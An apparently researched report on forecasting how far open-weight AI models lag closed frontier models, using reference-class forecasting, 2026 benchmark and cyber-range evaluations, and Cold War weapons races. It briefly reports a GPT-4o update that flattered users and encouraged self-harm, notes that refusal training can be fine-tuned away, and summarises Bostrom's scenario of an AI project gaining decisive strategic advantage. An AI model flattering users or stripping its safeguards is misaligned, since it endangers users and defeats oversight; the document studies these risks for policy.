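# Forecasting the lag of open-weight AI models from the spread of earlier dual-use technologies

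## Open-weight models, the frontier and forecasting from past cases

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service. The most capable models have usually been closed, and open-weight models have matched them some months later. That lag matters because AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both useful and harmful applications. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps engineers repair them but also helps criminals exploit them. While only closed models have such a skill, a few companies can decide who uses it and watch for abuse. They lose that control once an open-weight model has the same skill.

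One way to forecast the lag is to look at earlier technologies that their first makers tried to keep to themselves, such as nuclear weapons, missiles, cryptography, stealth aircraft and advanced chips. Rivals matched some of these within months but took decades to match others.

### What publishing the weights does

Training a language model produces its weights, the numbers that store almost everything it has learned. The model turns a user's text into numbers, runs them through a very long series of calculations with the weights, and turns the result back into text. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of general-purpose AI, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

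The same review distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are free of any restriction. Most downloadable models fall in between, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data or training code. "Open-weight" therefore describes them better than the more common "open source".

Anyone who holds the weights can run the model privately and adapt it, for instance to a language that commercial developers neglect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, adds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can build on a model that no provider can change or withdraw. Some of AISI's own safety research requires access to weights. Open weights can also help defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Hugging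 Face, the main website for sharing models, turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself, after commercial models refused to analyse material from a live attack.

The same freedom lets users remove safeguards. Developers of closed models protect them with filters, monitoring and account bans. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off the filters that came with it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is little more effective, because users can fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples) until it stops refusing. People have already made thousands of such variants. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial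 expertise and compute (processing power), so the risk of misuse for these models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

A developer also cannot take back the release of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but they cannot delete the copies on private machines. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.AI, conclude that the capability levels that trigger caution before release should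 be set lower for open-weight models.

### The frontier and the lag behind it

The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached at a given date. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model first reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. If the first closed model to complete a certain hacking exercise is released in January, and the first open-weight model to do so is released in June, the lag for that exercise is five months. AISI put the lag for cyber skills in mid-2026 at four to seven months, but the lag can differ for other skills.

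The lag is defined as the time between releases, which does not show when harm or protection will follow. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates this release-date lag from the time a particular actor needs to find an adequate substitute, and both of these from the moment when somebody deploys an attack or a defence. A criminal group may take months to put a new open-weight model to use, and a hospital may take longer still to repair its systems. The release-date lag is worth forecasting because it is the easiest of these to measure, but it does not give the date of the first attack.

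The lag of open-weight models can be compared with two different lags in the spread of earlier technologies. The follower lag is the time between the first developer's success and a second developer's. The public-availability lag is the time between the first success and the point when anyone can obtain the capability. These lags were very different for the atomic bomb, since the Soviet test ended the American monopoly but did not make the bomb available to the public. An open-weight release ends both lags at once, because a second developer has caught up and everyone else can obtain the result on the same day.

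A chokepoint is a stage of production so concentrated that whoever controls a few suppliers controls access to the technology. Uranium enrichment plants are a chokepoint for nuclear weapons. Closed frontier models are one for AI, since a government that regulates a handful of companies can reach every user of the strongest models. This chokepoint lasts only as long as the open-weight lag for a given capability.

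### Who needs a forecast

Defenders of computer networks have the most immediate use for a forecast of the lag. AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" because companies and public bodies with access to the best closed models can find and repair their weaknesses before the same capability becomes available without safeguards. How long they expect the lag to last affects which weaknesses they repair first, so a defender who plans for a year and gets four months may leave urgent ones unrepaired.

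Regulators often reason in terms of marginal risk, the extra danger that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a comparable open-weight model will appear in five months anyway, blocking a release delays that danger by five months at most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a problem with judging releases this way, which is that a series of them can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal. The same reasoning applies to developers when they decide what to publish. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an example from August 2025. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical questions about biological hazards, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model. Leading open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot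 AI performed about as well.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open-weight models as a hedge for governments that have no frontier developer of their own and could lose access to closed models. For these governments, the lag measures how much capability they would give up by falling back on open-weight models. Treaty designers need the forecast because an agreement among the few states that host frontier developers can govern a new capability directly only for about as long as the lag. If negotiation and ratification take longer than that, the agreement has to cover open-weight releases from the start or rely on other means.

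### The outside view

The method for making such a forecast comes from psychology. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information, which concerns the case at hand, such as the plot and author of a new novel, from distributional information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases, such as the sales of novels in general. People rely heavily on singular information, even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information. Planners do this when they estimate completion dates. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one is considerable. Planners who ask how long similar projects usually take don't have to imagine every mishap. Later writers call this approach the outside view, and call reasoning from the details of the case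 the inside view.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how Kahneman met this problem in his own work. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it needed another 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, was then asked to recall comparable teams. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He already knew this when he gave an optimistic estimate along with the others. The team finished eight years later.

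Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a three-step routine. The forecaster chooses a reference class of similar past cases, finds the distribution of outcomes in that class, then places the present case in the distribution and adjusts for any real difference. The British government adopted the method for transport projects in 2004. Its reference class for roads contained 172 completed projects, four-fifths of which had overruns of 32 percent or less. A planner willing to accept a one-in-five risk of overspending therefore adds 32 percent to the estimate. For rail, the figure is 57 percent. Reviewers who applied the rail figure to a planned tram line in Edinburgh raised its base cost from £255 million to £400 million, compared with the promoter's total of about £320 million.

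Adjusting for the case at hand is where wishful thinking can return. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) therefore demands strong evidence that a project really is better or worse than its class. Kahneman and Tversky had offered a formula for the size of the adjustment:

forecast = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past estimates of this kind and outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The publisher could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time, which gives a ρ of roughly 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If ρ were zero, the publisher should predict the average.

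Knowing the case also narrows the range of likely outcomes less than one would expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class, so a correlation ρ of 0.4 narrows it by only 8 percent. Few people have a record of predicting technological lags, so anyone who believes that AI is special, and that its lag will be much longer or shorter than the historical ones, has little basis for claiming a high ρ.

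### One case, many classes

Every case belongs to many classes, and the classes give different forecasts. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem, and no formula removes it. The publisher in Kahneman and Tversky's example could compare the new book with others by the same author, with books on the same topic or with hardcover novels in general. A broad class has plenty of data, but its cases may have little in common, and narrowing it to close matches leaves too few.

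A frontier AI model is harder to assign to a reference class than a novel. Great powers compete over it, as they did over nuclear weapons, but it is also a file, and files can spread in hours. Much of what goes into it is applied mathematics, which other people can discover independently. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. He also recommends the outside view as a guard against forecasters who deliberately bias their estimates, but it is a weaker guard here than in road building, because a company can choose nuclear weapons as its class if it wants policymakers to expect a long lag, or software if it wants them to expect a short one.

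Some forecasters avoid the choice by averaging. *Forecasting*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, recommends taking three to five historical examples, from different classes if necessary, and using their average as a baseline. To estimate how soon a safe technology becomes dangerous, it combines the examples of language models, nuclear technology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and gets two to five years. This may be adequate as a first guess, but the result still depends on which examples are chosen.

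Kahneman and Tversky had the better idea of comparing development projects in different industries by the percentage each went over budget, since their raw costs aren't sensibly comparable. Lags can be normalised in a similar way, by dividing each one by the time the leader needed to develop the technology or its next generation. By this measure, a four-year lag on a bomb and a four-month lag on an AI model may be similar.

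### Bostrom's table of technology races

In the fifth chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used historical lags to consider how large a lead one AI project was likely to have over the next. He also asked whether that lead could be large enough for a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning superiority sufficient for complete world domination. That depended on how the lead compared with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human to far superhuman ability.

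In one of his scenarios, a lead of a few months could be decisive. The takeoff lasts a year. Progress depends mainly on outside effort for the first nine months, and the system mostly improves itself for the last three. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12, while its rival, which started in month 6, doesn't reach the self-improving stage until month 15.

To find out what leads are realistic, Bostrom tabulated six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union had competed, with the years in which up to ten countries acquired each. The gap between the leader and the nearest follower was 1 month for human spaceflight, 4 months each for satellite launches and intercontinental missiles, 36 months for the fusion bomb, 49 for the fission bomb, and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. These gaps are longer than a takeoff of days or weeks and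 shorter than one of decades. Bostrom concluded that two projects would probably not go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that several would probably go through a slow one together.

He called the figures very approximate, and the lag for the fusion bomb is either one year or three, depending on what counts as catching up. The table dates the Soviet bomb to 1953, one year after the American one, but the gap of 36 months fits only a 1955 test, which an endnote describes as the first "true" fusion bomb.

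The table has further limits as a guide to the open-weight lag. The same two rivals came first and second in all six races, and none of the six technologies became available to everyone. Bostrom thought that mathematical inventions, such as methods of encryption, were perhaps closer to AI. He wrote that large software projects might be closer still, but he gave no figures for them because developers release software in instalments and rival products are hard to compare. *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, lists the gaps between modern software projects as a subject for further research. It also includes a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, so anyone who predicts a lasting lead for a small group has to explain why AI is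 unusual.

Bostrom's six gaps have a mean of about 26 months and a median of 20, but neither is typical, because none of the gaps is between 4 and 36 months. The full range, from one month to five years, includes the open-weight lag of some months, but it would also include almost any lag that policymakers were seriously considering. A useful forecast needs more cases and a reason, chosen before looking at the observed lag, for grouping AI with the fast cases or the slow ones. The historical lags could then be tested as predictors of the observed one.

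## How large the open-weight gap is and how it is measured

Published estimates of the open-weight lag in 2026 range from about two to eight months. The testers used different models, tasks, and rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Anyone checking a historical forecast against the observed lag has to know which of these lags it was meant to predict.

### The lag formula

The calculation starts with a score. Testers run an open-weight model on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and combine the results into a single number S. They then look for the first closed model that scored at least as high:

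lag = D − T

Here D is the date the developer published the weights, and T is the date a closed model first reached S. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this formula to scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does the same with a related index from the same company. Its main example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026. Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November. The model scored 337 and had a lag of 64 days, measured from the date Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, reached that level.

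The lag depends on the choice of D. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had already announced the model on 23 October. Using that date would give a lag of 52 days, which is the better figure for the follower lag, but nobody outside Moonshot could download the model until November.

By 3 December, Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had risen to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. The best open-weight model's lag behind closed models grows by one day every day, then drops when a stronger open-weight model appears. The lag is therefore lowest at release, and an average over all days is higher.

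Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July 2026. These lags and the 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro show no clear trend.

The formula leaves out every level that open-weight models have yet to reach. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody knew how long that lead would last. Defenders who want to know how long today's best capability will stay closed are asking about these omitted levels. They can use past lags to estimate the answer only if open-weight developers keep catching up at the same pace.

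### Putting different tests on one scale

To find T, testers need scores that are comparable from year to year. Benchmarks don't stay useful long enough to provide them, because a test that distinguished between the best models in 2023 is too easy for those of 2026, and many older models have no scores on the newer tests.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, deals with this through item response theory. Psychologists developed the method for exams, where it estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. CAISI (2026) treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

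pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. The odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing) are e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ, where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. Adding a fixed amount to a model's ability multiplies its odds on every task by the same factor. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

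CAISI scales its scores so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has roughly 12 times the odds of solving any given task (3 to the power of 460/200). DeepSeek V4 Pro should therefore solve a task about 7 percent of the time if GPT-5.5 solves it half the time, and 89 percent of the time if GPT-5.5 solves it 99 percent of the time.

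Easy tests hide large differences between models. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100 percent. On PortBench, a harder test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

The formula reduces a model to one number and assumes that a better model is better at everything by the same factor. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so a model that excels at mathematics but is poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither skill. Different weights would change the score and therefore the estimated lag.

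The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, also merges many benchmarks into one number. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. GPT-4 fits that estimate fairly well, since OpenAI released it in March 2023 and, by Epoch's count, DeepSeek-V2 caught up about 14 months later. In October 2025, however, Epoch calculated an average lag of only 3.5 months for the whole period since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely during that period. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Because the two studies cover overlapping periods, the estimate probably fell partly because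 the method changed and partly because open models caught up faster.

Epoch AI's next estimate put the average lag at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The October 2025 estimate was slightly shorter, but it averaged over levels of capability instead of days, so the increase is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind.

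CAISI estimated a lag twice as long that same spring. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The UK institute tests only cyber skills. In its July 2026 study, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could solve to some that require over ten years of security experience. It also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Breaking into it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the ranges. AISI trusted the second result less because it had only a few ranges. In unpublished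 tests of models from January to September 2025, it had measured lags of six to ten months.

The July study warned that GLM-5.2's four-month lag does not show how long open-weight models would take to match the jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from just before that jump.

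*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, compared with six and seven times for the best closed models. The institutes also tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. The institutes estimated its overall cyber ability from this one benchmark, so the margin of error is wide.

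By autumn 2026, open-weight models were close to the level closed models had reached in the spring. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an overview of the group's studies, gives a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October, measured on a cyber version of Epoch's index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published in November, did about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June. That is a lag of about five months, and AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July.

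The new ranges are harder than the old ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them, Doing Life, as a simulated small company with live antivirus software on every machine and cryptographically signed network traffic. AISI gave both models the same tools and cut them off from the internet. It disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, through Moonshot's service. *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished Doing Life in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two. Ten tries are too few to establish that the models are equal, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent. Neither model finished the hardest range, Zero Energy.

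These figures are for the largest models, which need more hardware than most people own. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. The public-availability lag is therefore longer for someone with a home computer than for someone who can rent a data-centre machine.

### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

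Epoch's May 2026 study also measured the gap in points. On an average day, the best closed model was 8 points ahead of the best open-weight one, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. In a later study, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing one by the other gives

8 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.57 years ≈ 7 months

Yet Epoch's comparison of dates gives four months for the same models. Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. A model that is probably somewhat worse can pass this test. DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 under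 a similar rule, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The remaining month is probably there because the division assumes that the frontier rises steadily, when it actually jumps whenever a company releases a stronger model. The two studies also used different versions of the index. In the May 2026 version, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a gap of 7.8 points. In the 1 September version, the gap between the same two models was 10.7 points. At 14 points a year, that revision adds two and a half months to the estimated lag.

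A defender who wants to know the earliest date a dangerous skill might be freely available should use the generous rule and plan for four months. The strict rule is better for supporting a claim that an open-weight model really is as good as an older closed one.

Because the lag is the capability gap divided by the frontier's rate of progress, it also depends on how fast the frontier moves. The frontier rose by only 6 points a year before September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, an open-weight model 7 points behind was 14 months behind, but at 14 points a year the same gap is a lag of six months. The lag can therefore shrink by more than half without open-weight models getting any closer to closed ones in capability. This may explain part of the lag's fall from about a year to a few months. A slowdown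 at the frontier could likewise lengthen the lag, even if open-weight developers worked as fast as before.

### Seven lags for one model

Several groups measured GLM-5.2 shortly after Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026, and their results show how much the size of the gap depends on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes the agency's own results and Z.ai's claims. The last row below applies the strict formula to Epoch's scores.

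| Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 (April and May 2026) | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
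| AISI, cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 7 months |

The weights were the same in every row, so the whole spread comes from the choice of tasks and rules.

The shortest estimate of the lag often comes from the developer. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with models released two months earlier, while CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. One explanation is that developers tune their models to public benchmarks, or that the answers are in the training data. Either would raise scores without improving performance on unfamiliar tasks as much. Held-out tests, whose questions are not public, guard against this. On PortBench, one such test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 above the later Opus 4.7 at coding. Epoch AI likewise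 notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, and suspects that open-weight developers work harder at raising public scores.

Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles that CAISI lists as public but that DeepSeek left out of its report. It solved 32 percent of them, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5. The two-month and eight-month estimates therefore differ partly because the tests behind them cover different skills. Here CAISI's result deserves more weight, because the agency committed to its benchmarks before it saw the scores, whereas DeepSeek could choose which ones to report.

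Some features of the government tests work against open-weight models. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI found that a prompt supplied by Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent, which suggests that other settings could matter too. In its cyber ranges, AISI also gave every model the same amount of text to work with rather than the same budget. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek some 70 times for the price of one Claude run, and the lag at equal cost may be shorter. The price advantage is much smaller against cheap closed models. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks and up to 41 percent more expensive on the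 other two.

Evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch estimates a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills and four for general ability, but the two estimates are for different models and dates. Kimi K3 also looked much weaker at hacking than on general tests. The Decoder suggests that this model may have learned partly from the answers of Anthropic's models, which seldom contain advanced attacks because Anthropic blocks such requests. For GLM-5.2, however, CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber skills than overall, at four months compared with six. The lag also varies among other skills. On a test of understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, Epoch found open-weight models about seven months behind in September 2026.

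Some of the estimates, such as CAISI's, compare the best Chinese models with the best American ones rather than open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons often give the same answer, because the leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. They can differ when a Chinese company keeps a strong model closed or an American company releases the weights of one. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, and it became the best American open-weight model. Raschka put it 175 days behind the frontier at release. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the open-weight lag would jump to about six months by his measure, although the Chinese companies would be no further behind.

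Every index works best for the period for which its tests were chosen. The version of the Artificial Analysis index that yaroslavvb used contains the hard benchmarks of 2026. Models from 2023 all score so low on it that their order is partly noise, so it is unsuitable for measuring early lags. Raschka therefore switched to an index designed for comparisons over time. AISI also had this problem, and in July it used only 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could include older models. Its December result used new ranges, so the finding that the lag was unchanged compares results from two different tests.

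The independent tests of general ability and hacking mostly support a lag of four to eight months for 2026. The estimates of two to three months for the Kimi models come from a single index and measure the lag on release day, when it is shortest.

### Closed models that the public cannot use

All of these estimates take T from models that outsiders could use or test. If a company has a stronger unreleased model, the true date is earlier and the true lag between the leading company and its open-weight followers is longer. Epoch and Raschka both give this warning with their figures.

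OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. An open-weight model that matched o3 would therefore have a lag almost four months longer if T were the date of the announcement rather than the release. The announcement date is only an upper limit for T, since OpenAI must have had the model working before it published results.

In a more recent case, Epoch AI recounts that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for an ordinary release and started a programme worth over $100 million to secure important software first. Mythos 5 followed in June 2026 and was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of about five months in hacking is measured from the release of Mythos 5. If Mythos Preview was already nearly as capable in April, the lag behind what Anthropic had built was closer to seven months.

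Open-weight developers can seem to speed up when leading companies delay their releases. Suppose that open-weight developers always take eight months to match a leading company's newest internal model. If the company releases each model immediately, the measured lag is eight months. If it starts holding each model back for five months, the measured lag falls to three, although open-weight developers are no faster. A shrinking lag is therefore poor evidence that copying has become easier if companies were delaying their strongest models at the time.

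Open-weight developers also limit and delay their releases. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, which it published 12 days after the announcement. Delays by open-weight developers lengthen the measured lag, while delays by closed developers shorten it. Neither group publishes the dates on which its models first worked, so nobody outside the companies can correct for both kinds of delay.

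## How long the second maker took: nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites

Cold War weapons and rockets are a good starting point for measuring the follower lag, because two governments wanted the same technologies and most test dates are public. The table covers the six technologies that Bostrom compared in *Superintelligence*. It uses the date of the first successful test or flight, except in the last row, which uses the date of entry into service.

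| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months | Bostrom's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 | 49 |
| Two-stage thermonuclear (fusion) bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, November 1955 | 36 | 36 |
| Intercontinental missile | USSR, August 1957 | US, November 1958 | 15 | 4 |
| Satellite launch | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | just under 4 | 4 |
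| Human spaceflight | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 1 | 1 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | about 60 | 60 |

The Soviet Union led in three of the six technologies. The United States caught up in all three within 15 months, and in about 7 months on average. The Soviet Union needed three to five years to match each technology in which the United States led. The lag therefore depended on which country was following as well as on what there was to copy.

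The American space and missile projects were also well advanced when the Soviet ones succeeded. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on American fears of falling behind in the 1940s and 1950s, a US missile test failed in June 1957, two months before the Soviet success, and a US satellite launch failed that December. If the December launch had worked, the satellite lag would have been two months instead of four. When two projects run side by side, the lag is only the gap between their finishing dates, so a single failed launch can double it. The Soviet bomb project, however, became a major effort only in 1945, and its lag therefore includes most of the work. Open-weight developers build their models alongside the closed ones, so the space race is the closer match in this respect.

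Five of the six lags agree with Bostrom's. Changing the sixth, for missiles, from 4 months to 15 raises the mean from about 26 months to 27.5 and the median from 20 to 25.5. The range is still one month to five years, so the revised table doesn't narrow a forecast any more than the original did.

### Which event to count

Bostrom's figure of four months for the missile fits the dates on which the first missiles entered service, September 1959 for the American Atlas and January 1960 for the Soviet R-7. The United States came first by that measure, and it had a larger lead in the number of missiles. In 1961 a new American intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four intercontinental missiles, when the United States had about forty. *Are you really in a race?* explains that the Soviet Union had decided against a build-up in 1958. American analysts missed this. In the summer of 1958, the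 Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1961 at the latest, because they assumed that the Soviet lead in testing meant a lead in weapons.

The lag for the fusion bomb depends on what counts as one. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's historians, who counted from the American test of November 1952 to the Soviet test of August 1953 and got nine months. The Soviet device had layers of fusion fuel and uranium around a fission core. It worked, but its designers could not scale it up as far as a two-stage weapon, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses and ignites a separate package of fusion fuel. Counting to the Soviet two-stage test of November 1955 gives a lag of 36 months. There is also a case for 20 months, counting from March 1954, when the United States first tested a two-stage design suitable for a bomb.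 The 1952 device needed so much refrigeration equipment that no aircraft could carry it.

The lag in human spaceflight was ten months, measured from Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth to John Glenn's in February 1962. It was one month only if Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight, which did not reach orbit, counts as equal to Gagarin's.

The date of a country's first fission bomb test is clear, but it is a poor guide to the country's arsenal. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan within four weeks of its first test, while the Soviet Union did not carry out its second test until September 1951, two years after its first. The United States therefore had longer to prepare for a Soviet nuclear attack than the 49 months between the two countries' first tests.

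Going from a first success to a large supply is much easier with AI models than with nuclear weapons. A country that has tested one bomb must still produce the material for each additional bomb, whereas copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Once an open-weight developer succeeds, hardware supply is the main limit on how many people can use the model.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

From 1945 to 1949, Americans tried to forecast a follower lag while it was still running. As the historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, their problem was easier than forecasting advanced AI. They had to consider only one rival and one technology, which they already knew in detail. Their answers still ranged from two years to never. The forecasts in the table come from Gordin, the US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* and Steury's *How the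 CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, wartime science administrators | autumn 1944 | 3 or 4 years | 1 to 2 years early |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 2 years late |
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | perhaps 2 years | over 1½ years early |
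| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | about 2 years late |
| CIA | July 1948 | most probably mid-1953 | 4 years late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | over 1 year late |

Bush and Conant made their estimate because they feared that President Roosevelt meant to keep the bomb an Anglo-American secret. They thought secrecy would preserve the lead for only a few years and might provoke the Soviet Union into an all-out effort. They proposed sharing scientific information through an international body with the right to inspect laboratories and factories. Their forecast looks even more accurate if the three or four years are counted from the first American test rather than from 1944. Four years from that test is July 1949, six weeks before the Soviet test.

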